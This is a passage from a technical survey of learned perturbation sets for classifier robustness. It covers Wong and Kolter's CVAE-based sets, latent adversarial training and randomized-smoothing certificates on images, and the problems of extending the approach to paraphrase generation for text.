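Wong and Kolter reply that a large over-approximation error need not be a fault. A digit turned 45 degrees to the left is far, in pixel distance, from the same digit turned 45 degrees to the right, and a set of rotations ought to contain both. They are right, so nobody should simply minimise the error. But a large error can also come from pictures that have lost their label, and telling these from legitimate distant rotations requires someone to look at the distant members or judge them by something other than pixel distance.

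### Four measurements

Because the theorems are so loose, the quality of a learned set has to be measured on held-out pairs. Wong and Kolter compute four mean squared errors over pixel values for each test pair and average each error over the test set.

| Measure | Calculation for one pair | CIFAR10 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder approximation error | Take the encoder's mean, move it to the edge of the ball if it lies outside, and decode it | 0.005 |
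| PGD approximation error | Start from that point and search the ball for the output nearest to x̃, with 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) | 0.006 |
| Expected approximation error | Decode five random draws from the ball and average their errors | 0.029 |
| Over-approximation error | Start from a random point and search the ball for the output farthest from x̃, with 50 gradient steps | 0.17 |

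The first two may overestimate the δ of the necessary subset property, since a better search might find a closer output. The last may be an underestimate, since a better search might find a worse output.

The PGD result is odd, because the search should not raise the error from 0.005 to 0.006. Its fixed steps, each a twentieth of the radius, are presumably too large to settle near a point that is already good. In the lighting experiments, the same search cut the error from 0.019 to 0.006. The CIFAR10 set probably contains closer copies too, because the encoder's random draws reach an error of 0.00057, roughly a ninth of the error at its mean. The decoder was trained only on random draws, which in 500 dimensions almost never fall close to the mean.

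The expected approximation error can be a poor proxy for sufficient likelihood, although Locus Lab treats the two as equivalent. Suppose half of the draws reproduce x̃ exactly and the other half miss it by a total squared error of 100. The expected likelihood is then half of its maximum, but the average error is 50, which gives a likelihood bound of about 10⁻¹¹ of the maximum.

A low expected error is the wrong target, because a set containing only one blurred picture can have a lower expected error than a faithful set. Let V be the average squared distance between the real changed versions of a picture and their mean. A generator that always outputs this blurred mean has an expected error of V, while a perfect generator, whose draws follow the same distribution as the real versions, has an expected error of 2V. An expected error of 0.029 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing V.

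Two models can cover the real changes about equally well but differ greatly in what else their sets contain. Of the four errors, only the over-approximation error measures this difference. For MNIST digits with random pixel noise, Wong and Kolter trained one fully connected and one convolutional CVAE. Their PGD errors were 0.25 and 0.27, and both had an expected error of 0.32, but their over-approximation errors were 0.65 and 0.35. Wong and Kolter think the convolutional network probably limits the size of the set.

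Even the smallest of these errors matters for robustness. Locus Lab argues that the worst loss over the learned set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the observed changes. This holds exactly only if the set contains the observed changes, with δ = 0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.07 per pixel value, more than twice the common adversarial radius of 8/255. Even smaller changes can fool an ordinary classifier. A classifier could therefore label every member of the frog's learned set correctly and still fail on the real foggy photograph, unless its prediction also stays the same over the remaining distance to that photograph.

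## How well did robust training and certification work on images?

In 2020, Wong and Kolter used their learned sets to train image classifiers and tested the classifiers by attack and by certification. Training against the set clearly improved accuracy under attack. Certification worked only for small parts of the latent ball, and some of the certificates depend on images generated from latent points far outside it. Wu and colleagues later obtained exact proofs, but for much smaller networks and very small balls. The 2020 figures compare the training methods of that time and do not measure what classifiers can do now.

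### Adversarial training in latent space

Latent adversarial training searches for bad changes among latent vectors instead of pixel changes. Write g(u, x) for the picture that the generator makes from u and x, with the prior network's shift and scaling included. For a training image x with label y, the search starts at u = 0 and repeats the step

u ← u + a · ∇/‖∇‖,

where ∇ is the gradient of the loss ℓ(h(g(u, x)), y) with respect to u, and a is the step length. Whenever u leaves the latent ball, the search shrinks it back to length ε. After the last step, training updates the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss on g(u, x). The generator stays fixed throughout.

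When training on CIFAR10, Wong and Kolter took seven steps of length 5.6 in the full ball of radius 28, enough to reach the edge from the centre. The classifier was a 28-layer residual network, a standard design at the time. Training took 28 hours on one consumer graphics card. They attacked the trained classifier with fifty steps, each a twentieth of the radius being tested.

They compared this method with training on the benchmark's own corrupted images (plain augmentation) and with training on random draws from the learned set. They tuned the learning rate for plain augmentation and used the same rate for the other two, which, if anything, favours plain augmentation. The table also includes a classifier that other researchers trained against pixel changes in a norm ball with p = ∞. All figures are percentages.

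| Training | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Robust, ε = 2.7 | Robust, ε = 3.9 | Robust, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Plain augmentation | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
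| Pixel adversarial training | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The three radii cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes of real corruptions. At radius 3.9, latent adversarial training reaches 66.1% and plain augmentation 37.2%. At radius 10.2, they reach 55.6% and 17.8%. The paper's text instead compares the 66% at radius 3.9 with the 17.8% at radius 10.2.

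Most of the gain comes from the generator rather than the search. At radius 3.9, training on random draws brings robust accuracy to 63.3%, and the search adds less than three points. At 10.2, the search adds twelve points. On real corruptions, the two methods score about the same, 90.3% and 90.5%. Both beat training on the real corruptions, probably because the generator can keep producing new variations, while the data set has only twelve fixed copies of each image. The accuracies on real corruptions are the strongest evidence in the table because they don't depend on how well the generator models corruptions.

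The robust accuracies depend on the generator, which supplied the attacks in both training and testing. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that training against a threat model should give the best results on that threat model. They report no robust accuracy at radius 28, the radius they chose for the set. A quarter of the codes lie beyond radius 10.2, many of them for weather, so we don't know how accurate the classifier is on the worst fog in the set.

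Pixel adversarial training, shown in the last row of the table, used no corrupted images. It does far worse than plain augmentation on real corruptions (71.2% against 87.7%) but better against the latent search (50.7% against 37.2% at radius 3.9). One explanation is that the search, which can adjust 500 latent coordinates, may find not only difficult blur or fog but also ways to make the decoder add faint pixel patterns like those in ordinary adversarial examples. The attacked pictures in the paper look like reasonable corruptions to Wong and Kolter, but faint patterns would be hard to see. If so, part of the improvement in robust accuracy is resistance to these patterns rather than to corruptions such as blur and fog.

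### Lighting

In the lighting experiment, the classifier labels each pixel of an indoor scene with a material such as fabric, plastic or paper, and accuracy is the share of pixels it labels correctly. Wong and Kolter tested on 30 held-out scenes. Half, three quarters and all of the codes of real lighting changes fall within radii of 7.35, 8.81 and 17, respectively.

| Training | Real lighting | Robust, ε = 7.35 | Robust, ε = 8.81 | Robust, ε = 17 |
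|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| All photographed lightings | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Latent adversarial training again does best under attack, with 35.4% against 27.1% at the full radius, but this time it loses 3.5 points on real photographs. Training on random draws does worse than training on the photographs in every column, the reverse of the CIFAR10 result. A likely reason is that typical draws from the lighting model lie more than twice as far from the centre as typical real codes, so they are poor substitutes for real photographs, which are already plentiful at 25 per scene.

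The advantage also grows with the radius, from 1.4 points in the ball that holds half the codes to 2.3 in the ball that holds three quarters and 8.3 in the full ball. Only the last quarter of the codes lies between the two larger radii, and at the full radius some attacks cast dark shadows over the objects. Much of the 8.3-point gain may therefore come from lighting that nobody would photograph, or from scenes in which the material is no longer visible.

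### How a random vote gives a certificate

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, so Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing to obtain certificates. This method classifies an input by majority vote over randomly changed copies of it. They adapted a procedure that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter had published in 2019, adding noise in the latent space instead of to the pixels.

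Let v be a random vector whose k coordinates are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier at a latent point u returns the label that h(g(u + v, x)) takes most often as v varies. Suppose that at u = 0 the winning label has probability p, with p above ½. Moving the centre of the noise by a distance r changes this probability, but it cannot fall below

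Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than t. The worst case arises when a flat boundary, perpendicular to the move, separates the latent vectors that receive the winning label from the rest. The bound stays above ½ as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p),

so the winning label cannot change anywhere in a ball of that radius. If the label wins 84% of the vote, the radius is about σ, and if it wins 97.7%, the radius is about 2σ. The argument makes no assumption about what h and g do inside, so it works for networks of any size.

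The procedure estimates p because it can't be computed exactly. It first classifies 100 random pictures to choose the label to test. It then classifies 10,000 new ones to get a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. If the bound is above ½, the certified radius is σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

The number of votes limits the radius. Even when all 10,000 votes agree, p may be slightly below 1, and the confidence bound is the solution of

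p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001,

which is 0.99931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.20, a noise level of σ = 0.84 cannot certify a radius above 0.84 × 3.20 ≈ 2.7. Wong and Kolter worked backwards in this way from the radii 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 to the noise levels 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19. The second column of the next table gives the typical length of the noise, which for normal noise in k dimensions is close to σ√k.

| σ | Noise length | Clean | Twelve corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Certified, ε = 2.7 | Certified, ε = 3.9 | Certified, ε = 10.2 |
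|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 19 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 27 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 71 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 (doubtful) | 39.4 | 0 |

The certified 86.7% in the last row may be a copying error, since it equals the clean accuracy. If it were right, every clean image that the classifier gets right would also be certified at radius 2.7. A certificate at that radius takes about 80% of the vote, and one at 3.9 takes about 89%. The certified share would have to stay level up to 80% of the vote and then drop by more than half before 89%.

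At the two lower noise levels, smoothing improves accuracy on the twelve corruptions to about 92.5%, two points above latent adversarial training. It does worse on the unseen corruptions, reaching 84% compared with 89.9% for latent adversarial training. At σ = 3.19, accuracy on the unseen corruptions drops to 65.0%, below that of a classifier with standard training.

### Why nothing was certified at 10.2

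No image was certified at a radius of 10.2 because that requires a unanimous vote, and no image received one. Wong and Kolter chose the highest noise level, σ = 3.19, so that 10,000 agreeing votes would just reach this radius. A single dissenting vote lowers the certified radius to about 9.9. The other two noise levels also require unanimity at their own target radii, where 34.7% and 15.3% of the images achieved it.

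Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the noise gets further from what the generator has learned. Wong and Kolter suggest this explanation, but they put the length of the noise at about 23, towards the boundary of the set. That figure appears to be wrong. Their architecture tables list 512 outputs for the encoder and 500 inputs for the decoder, and with σ = 3.19 either number gives a length of 71 or 72. A length of 23 is roughly √512, which would be the value for σ = 1. The actual length is about two and a half times the radius of the ball, and practically none of the noise falls inside.

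The mismatch is larger for lighting. Wong and Kolter used σ = 6.90 in a latent space of 256 dimensions, which gives noise of length 110, compared with a ball of radius 17. The smoothed classifier certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35. Its accuracy under real lighting was 30.7%, lower than that of a classifier trained under one fixed lighting. They describe this as certifying robustness to half of lighting changes. The radius does cover half the codes, but the guarantee applies only to the 12.4% of pixels that were certified.

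These certificates are still valid, because the argument behind them allows g to be any function, but they are harder to interpret. When the noise falls outside the ball, the majority vote counts the classifier's predictions on pictures that nobody has compared with real corruptions, and the decoder did not train on latent vectors of that length. The classifier did train on such pictures and may recognise whatever trace of the frog remains in them. But its majority prediction on them is weak evidence about how it treats a frog in real fog, even if that prediction is certified not to change.

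One can calculate how far certification can go while the noise stays inside. If the ball has radius R, the noise fits when σ√k ≤ R, so the certified radius is at most about

RΦ⁻¹(p)/√k.

For CIFAR10, with R = 28, k = 500 and a unanimous vote of 10,000, this limit is 4.0, just over the median code length. For lighting it is 3.4, less than half the median of 7.35. Even a million votes would raise the CIFAR10 limit only to about 5.4. Using fewer latent dimensions would help more, if the generator could still reproduce the changes. The best CIFAR10 result with noise largely inside the ball is thus 66.1% at radius 2.7, and a ball of that radius contains a quarter of the codes.

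Discarding the noise that falls outside the ball would not make the larger radii valid. The formula relies on a normal distribution and its shifted copy overlapping everywhere. If the noise is cut off at the ball's edge, a shift moves some of it to places where none fell before, and the votes contain no information about the classifier there.

### The vote needs the clean picture

Wong and Kolter describe smoothing as a way to prove, with high probability, that no adversarial examples exist. In latent space, the certificate for a clean picture x of a frog covers votes over g(u + v, x), where u is the code for some fog and v is random noise. Taking that vote requires the clean picture, but a deployed classifier receives only the foggy one, x̃ = g(u, x). The prediction procedure would then take a vote over g(v, x̃), which adds a random corruption to an already foggy picture, and the certificate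 does not cover that vote.

For pixel noise there is no difference between the two votes. There g(z, x) = x + z, and adding u and then v gives the same result as adding u + v. The certificate carries over to the changed input because

g(v, g(u, x)) = g(u + v, x).

A learned generator need not satisfy this equation, and the CVAE objective doesn't encourage it to. For example, adding snow to a foggy image doesn't produce the image decoded from the point halfway between the snow and fog codes. A certificate at radius 2.7 therefore doesn't guarantee the smoothed classifier's prediction on a blurred photograph, even if that photograph belongs to the learned set. The same condition matters when the noise consists of random rewordings.

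### Proofs over the joined network

Wu and colleagues certify the classifier without a vote by attaching the generator to its front and treating the two as one network. With the image x fixed, the only input left is the latent vector z, and the software has to prove that no z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ leads to a wrong label. A successful proof covers the classifier's own answer on every picture in the set, with no chance of error from sampling. The classifier receives the changed picture directly, so it doesn't need the clean one at prediction time.

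The generator's last layer makes verification difficult. Most layers in these networks are piecewise linear, which verification software handles well, but image generators usually end in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. Each pixel value has its own sigmoid, so an MNIST digit has 784 and a CIFAR10 picture has 3,072. Wu and colleagues first replace each curve with the region between two straight lines that enclose it. This enlarges the set of possible pictures, so a proof for the enlarged set also holds for the original.

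If the proof fails, the software returns a counterexample, which may be spurious because it uses pixel values that lie between the lines but off the curve. If it is spurious, the method adds a bent line that touches the true curve at that point and excludes the false value, then tries again. It adds at most 30 such lines in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round, until it finds a proof or a genuine counterexample, or times out. On sheared MNIST digits, for one pair of networks, the straight lines alone certified an average radius of 0.104. Treating the piecewise-linear layers exactly raised it to 0.139, and adding the bent lines raised it to 0.157. For fog on CIFAR10, the radii were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287.

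Wu and colleagues then took 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change and counted the proofs that finished within 20 minutes. Some of their results follow.

| Data and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

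The missing images include timeouts as well as real failures, so 4 proofs for shear do not mean 96 wrong answers.

The method can also be used to compare ways of training. On sheared digits at δ = 0.1, the certified share was 62.4% after standard training, 73.8% after pixel adversarial training and 86.6% after training on images from a learned model of the change, the approach of Robey, Hassani and Pappas. Training methods with similar average accuracy can have very different certified shares. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across data sources, had an average accuracy of 78.7% on generated images, close to the 79.5% for pixel adversarial training, but a certified share of only 37.0%.

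These sets are very small. The latent space has eight dimensions, and a random draw from the prior typically has a length of about 2.8. Even if δ = 0.5 limits each coordinate separately, which is the most generous reading, fewer than one draw in 2,000 falls inside the set. Each set is also centered on the prior network's mean, and the training shears ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, so a certified set probably contains digits with a moderate shear and excludes the upright original. Wu and colleagues set δ to round numbers instead of fitting it to held-out pairs, so it is unclear what share of real shears or fogs a proof covers.

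The networks are small too. The largest digit classifier has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the CIFAR10 classifiers have two convolutional layers with three filters each. Wu and colleagues describe the networks' small size as a limitation and expect verification software to improve.

Their sheared digits have since become a benchmark for such software. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list it in the regular track, which required votes from at least half of the participating teams. Its joined networks have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters, and six of the eight teams entered a tool for it. The competition grew from 20 benchmarks to 25 the following year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earns ten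 points for either a correct proof or a correct counterexample, so a high score is evidence of capable software but not of a robust classifier.

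## What changes when the perturbed object is a sentence?

The definition of a learned perturbation set does not mention pixels, and Wong and Kolter write that their approach requires only pairs of original and changed examples. One could therefore train g on sentences and their rewordings and take a latent ball as before. But the proofs and attacks also rely on properties of pictures that sentences lack. A picture is a list of numbers that can each change by any small amount, whereas a sentence is a string of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has no word halfway between "safe" and "unsafe".

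### A decoder that chooses words

In the image model, x̃ is the decoder's output plus normal noise, so the log-likelihood amounts to a squared distance. You can't add normal noise to a word, and a squared distance between sentences isn't much use either, because one extra word at the start shifts all the others, so the two sentences differ at almost every position.

Text decoders usually build a sentence from left to right, giving every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained a variational autoencoder with such a decoder to reproduce single sentences. For a paraphraser, the decoder also receives the original sentence x. If x̃ consists of the words w₁ to w_T, then

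p(x̃ | z, x) = p(w₁ | z, x) · p(w₂ | w₁, z, x) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1}, z, x).

Training can still maximise the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence. Part of Theorem 1 survives as well, although Wong and Kolter prove it only for normal noise. The step that finds a good latent vector needs a reconstruction cost that is never negative, and −log p(x̃ | z, x) qualifies, because the probability of a sentence cannot exceed 1. If C is the average cost over the encoder's distribution, then some latent vector within the theorem's radius satisfies

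p(x̃ | z, x) ≥ exp(−C / (1 − α)).

When this probability is above ½, every word of x̃ is the most probable one at its position, so a decoder that always takes the most probable word will produce x̃. With α = 0.5, the bound guarantees this only if C is below 0.35. Bowman and colleagues measured an average C of 99 per sentence on newspaper text, which gives a bound of about 10⁻⁸⁶. A paraphraser should do better because it receives the original sentence, but it would have to predict the exact wording of x̃ almost perfectly for the theorem to guarantee that x̃ is in the learned set.

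### What a small latent step does

A decoder that picks the most probable word at each position is deterministic, and it divides the latent ball into regions where every latent vector gives the same sentence. At the border between two regions, two words are equally probable at some position. Crossing the border replaces one word with the other, and later words may change too, because each depends on the words before it.

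Bowman and colleagues decoded points along a straight line between two latent vectors. One step changed "i want to be with you" to "i do n't want to be with you", reversing the meaning, and the next step produced the same negated sentence. Points between a fog code and a blur code decode to intermediate images, but there is no intermediate sentence between a sentence and its negation, and the KL penalty does nothing to keep the two apart in latent space.

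The learned set is finite if sentences have a maximum length. In principle, one could certify a classifier by running it on every member, which is impossible for a continuous set of pictures. But finding all the members is difficult. A thousand random draws have a 37% chance of missing a region that holds a thousandth of the probability, and an attacker who may choose any z in the ball can still pick one from that region and use the sentence it produces.

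Gradient attacks fail because, within a region, the classifier's loss does not depend on z. The gradient is therefore zero, and the step u ← u + a · ∇/‖∇‖ divides zero by zero. One remedy is to pass the classifier a weighted average of word vectors instead of a single word. Most such averages correspond to no word, which brings back the gap between vectors and sentences that Casadio and colleagues describe. Bowman and colleagues also tried a decoder that does not take its previous words as input. Generation is then fully differentiable, but the output is no longer English ("i i hear some of of of").

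Other methods apply gradients to continuous vectors instead of words. Diffusion models generate by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) describes how to steer one with a classifier trained on its intermediate vectors. The method needs an extra term in its objective to keep the text fluent, which suggests that an unrestrained gradient search would lead to bad sentences. *ParaGuide* (2023) uses gradients to steer a diffusion paraphraser towards a chosen style. In *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024), learned noise multiplies a language model's internal features so that their distribution resembles the one that real paraphrases produce. These methods make a smooth search possible, but if the search stays among internal features, nobody can read the results to check whether they preserve the meaning.

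Randomized smoothing needs no gradients, and its guarantee also covers a generator of sentences. However, the certified radius is still a distance in latent space, and a ball of that radius may contain thousands of rewordings or just one.

When a decoder samples each word instead of taking the most probable one, a single z gives a distribution over strings. The standard formula for word probabilities gives every word a value above zero, so every possible string has nonzero probability, including those that change the meaning. A set like S(x) therefore requires either a deterministic decoder or a rule that excludes improbable strings.

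### Posterior collapse

The image models made heavy use of their latent vectors. Wong and Kolter report average KL divergences of 22.2 for the transformed digits, 65.8 for lighting and 69.3 for the CIFAR10 corruptions. When Bowman and colleagues trained their text model in the ordinary way, the KL divergence went to zero in almost every run. This failure is called posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every sentence and the decoder does not use z.

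Posterior collapse happens because the decoder receives the preceding words during training and can predict the next one well without z. Early in training, z is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to ignore it. The encoder then receives almost no signal about how to make z useful, and the KL penalty pulls its output to the prior. An image decoder with independent noise in each pixel doesn't receive the target's other pixels, so it can't use them in place of z.

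Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. They started training with no KL penalty and raised its weight gradually, and they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. With both in place, the KL divergence on the newspaper text was 2, out of a total loss of 101, compared with a loss of 100 for a plain language model with no latent vector. When they hid all the preceding words, the KL divergence rose to 15, but the model no longer wrote English. Since the average KL divergence limits the information z can carry, a value of 2 is enough to choose among about seven equally likely alternatives (e² ≈ 7.4), and 15 among about three million.

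Later work controls the KL term more finely. *On the Importance of the Kullback-Leibler Divergence Term in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) proposes setting its size explicitly. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) recommends combining a gradual penalty with a threshold below which the KL term is ignored, citing evidence that this combination works best for little extra effort. A very weak penalty causes the opposite problem. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that the model then approaches a deterministic autoencoder, which gives each sentence an isolated code. Bowman and colleagues decoded points between two such codes and got strings like "horses are to buy any groceries", many of which a latent ball would contain.

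Because of collapse, a smaller KL divergence in the theorems does not always mean a better perturbation set. At a KL divergence of zero, the radius in Theorem 1 takes its smallest possible value, ρ. On images, the problem is at least visible in the output, because the decoder has to average the different changes to a picture. A text decoder can instead reproduce the exact distribution of rewordings by random word choice while ignoring z, so the model can satisfy the sufficient likelihood property as well as any model could. If one then switches to deterministic decoding to obtain a set, every point in the ball yields the same sentence. With random decoding, the sentences vary but are unrelated to z, so neither shrinking the ball nor searching it makes any difference.

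Collapse is hard to recognise from the radius that the rule selects. In a fully collapsed model, the encoder's mean equals the prior's mean for every pair, so the largest code length on held-out pairs is zero. Partial collapse gives a small radius, but so can a model that has learned to describe rewordings concisely. Worse, collapse makes robustness easy to certify. If the ball decodes to a single sentence and the classifier labels it correctly, robust accuracy and certified accuracy on that input are perfect at any radius. Anyone who reports a certificate over a text generator's latent ball should therefore also report how many different sentences the ball produces under deterministic decoding. Reporting the KL divergence is not enough, because a value above zero shows only that the encoder's distribution differs from the prior's.

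### Paraphrase models with a latent variable

The model in *A Deep Generative Framework for Paraphrase Generation* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) is similar to Wong and Kolter's. Its encoder takes a sentence and a paraphrase of it, and its decoder takes the sentence and a latent vector of 1,100 numbers. The main difference is that its prior is a standard normal for every sentence, so no prior network shifts or stretches the ball to suit the input.

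The model's training data were pairs of questions that Quora, a question-and-answer site, had marked as duplicates. Three people rated the outputs for 100 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated questions scored 3.57 for relevance to the original and 4.08 for readability, while the real duplicates scored 4.82 and 4.94. The model turned one question about training institutes in Pune into a question about institutes in Hyderabad. A classifier that sorts questions by topic should give both the same label, but a system that has to find an institute should treat them differently. Whether that output belongs in S(x) therefore depends on the task and can't be determined from the training pairs.

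The model also needed a lot of data. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference, here the real duplicate. In one version of the model, average BLEU rose from 13.9 with 50,000 training pairs to 26.2 with 150,000. For the transformed digits, 59,000 pairs had been enough.

Gupta and colleagues do not report a KL divergence, so we cannot tell from their results how much the latent vector contributes. *Improved Paraphrase Generation via Controllable Latent Diffusion* (Zou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides a hint by comparing several paraphrasers on Quora questions. BART is a pretrained encoder-decoder model for text. The diversity column gives the percentage of four-word sequences that are distinct across the outputs. The human ratings range from 0 to 6 and also cover two other data sets.

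| Model | BLEU with reference | BLEU with original | Diversity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no latent variable | 33.7 | 54.3 | 57.2 | 4.47 |
| BART as a conditional variational autoencoder | 32.2 | 40.5 | 55.4 | 4.26 |
| Latent diffusion | 36.6 | 36.5 | 73.2 | 4.59 |

The autoencoder changes the original more than plain BART does, but its five random samples are no more diverse than plain BART's five most probable outputs. For "what should i do to improve my tennis?", two of the autoencoder's samples were identical and the others differed by a few words. The samples would be this similar if the latent vector had little influence, but Zou and colleagues don't report a KL divergence either, and a short question may have few natural rewordings.

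Their own model does better on every measure in the table. It starts from random noise, removes the noise in 25 steps guided by the original question, and passes the result to BART's decoder. The decoder receives only this result, so it cannot ignore its latent input as a collapsed model does. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a large language model without a latent ball, got an even higher human rating (4.92) after training on the same data.

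One could define a perturbation set from the diffusion model by restricting its starting noise to a ball and using a deterministic sampler, but Zou and colleagues do not do this. The noise would be an awkward latent space because it has 768 numbers for each of up to 96 positions. No encoder maps a real rewording to its starting noise, so applying the rule for choosing a radius would first require a way to run the diffusion process backwards. Fluent output can also have the wrong meaning. In the paper's step-by-step example, a question about losing weight without dieting becomes one about losing weight "without doing exercise or diet".

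A perturbation set can also be built from discrete codes instead of a ball. *Hierarchical Sketch Induction for Paraphrase Generation* (Hosking, Tang and Lapata, 2022) represents a sentence's meaning by a vector and its form by three codes, each with 16 possible values. During training, the model reconstructs a sentence from one input with the same meaning and another with the same form. To paraphrase, it keeps the meaning vector, predicts suitable codes and decodes. The codes allow 16³ = 4,096 forms for each sentence, so with a fixed meaning vector and deterministic decoding, a computer could run a classifier on the whole set.

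On Quora questions, Hosking and colleagues report a BLEU of 33.1 with the reference rewording and 40.4 with the original question. A variational autoencoder with an ordinary normal latent vector scored 27.2 and 51.1, so it matched the reference less closely and copied more of the original. When they took the codes from a real rewording instead of predicting them, BLEU with the reference rose to 50.5. The 4,096 forms therefore include much closer matches than the model's first choice. This is encouraging for a perturbation set, although a BLEU of 50 is still far from the exact wording.

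Gupta et al. and Zou et al. both aimed to produce good paraphrases, and neither group tested a classifier over a set of latent vectors.

### The two properties for text

The necessary subset property can keep its form, with a real rewording as x̃, but the distance d has to change, and the obvious candidates give conflicting results. Edit distance counts the words one must insert, delete or replace. Embedding distance compares the vectors that a network assigns to the two sentences. Mutual entailment holds when anyone who accepts either sentence must also accept the other. The next table applies them to an invented sentence, "The drug is safe to take with wine." The embedding column is only a rough expectation, since the values depend on the network.

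| Candidate | Edits | Embedding distance | Mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe to take with wine. | 1 | Small | No, they contradict each other |
| The drug is safe to take with alcohol. | 1 | Small | No, it entails the original but not the reverse |
| Drinking wine while on this medication is harmless. | 8 | Larger | Yes |

Edit distance ranks the only true paraphrase last. Embeddings can fail in the same way, because they often place opposite meanings close together. Bowman and colleagues observed this with the sentences "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile".

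Mutual entailment is the right test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, but it cannot serve as d. Any true rewording x̃ has the same meaning as x, so the set containing only x would satisfy the necessary subset property perfectly for every rewording, without a generator. Embedding distance has a milder form of this problem, since a good embedding already puts x near its paraphrases. Even word overlap can reward copying. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, returning the Quora question unchanged gave a BLEU of 34.5 with the reference, higher than their model's 33.1.

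Text needs two separate tests because one inserted word can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a small enough change to a picture rarely alters what it shows. The first test should use a distance between wordings, such as edit distance, to measure how close the set comes to the real rewording. That distance should be smaller than the distance from the unchanged original to that rewording. The second test should use entailment, or a judgement suited to the task, to decide whether each member of the set preserves the label.

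The sufficient likelihood property becomes

P(x̃ | x) = E[p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ δ,

where E averages over z drawn from the latent ball. For images this was a density, and a draw near x̃ contributed almost as much as an exact match. For text it is the probability of one exact string, and a draw that differs by a comma contributes nothing unless the decoder also gives x̃ itself some probability at that z.

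This limits how large δ can be. Suppose x has M equally good rewordings and the generator gives each of them the same probability p. The probabilities of different strings cannot add up to more than 1, so Mp ≤ 1 and

p ≤ 1/M.

A sentence with ten places that can each be worded in two ways has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rewordings, so a generator that treats them as equally likely can give each a probability of at most about 0.001. With twenty such places, the limit is about one in a million. A generator would therefore fail to meet a fixed δ on exactly those sentences that people can express in the most ways. If the decoder is deterministic, the latent vector alone determines the rewording, and selecting among 1,024 equally common rewordings requires an average KL divergence of at least log 1,024 ≈ 6.9. The text model with a KL divergence of 2 is well below that.

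Averaging P(x̃ | x) over the M rewordings does not help. A generator that returns all of them equally often has an average of 1/M, and so does one that always returns the same one. The average of log P(x̃ | x) does separate the two, since it is −log M for the first generator, the best possible value, and minus infinity for the second. It still gives no credit for near misses. To include those, one can ask for the probability that a random draw x′ falls within r edits of x̃,

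P(d(x′, x̃) ≤ r) ≥ δ,

and count only the draws that also preserve the label.

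## Which paraphrase collections can serve as training pairs?

Several public collections have enough sentence pairs to train a paraphraser, but in many of them, a sizeable share of the pairs contain sentences with different meanings. Training does not check labels, so the generator learns whatever relation the collectors accepted, and their rule for accepting a pair is in effect the threat model. That rule was a program for the image corruptions, but for text it is usually an instruction to raters or a side effect of where someone found the pairs.

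### News, duplicate questions and captions

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) consists of pairs of news sentences. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, searched clusters of related articles for similar sentences, used a classifier to pick likely paraphrases, and asked people to judge 5,801 pairs. The judges accepted 3,900 of them (67%) as paraphrases and agreed with each other 84% of the time.

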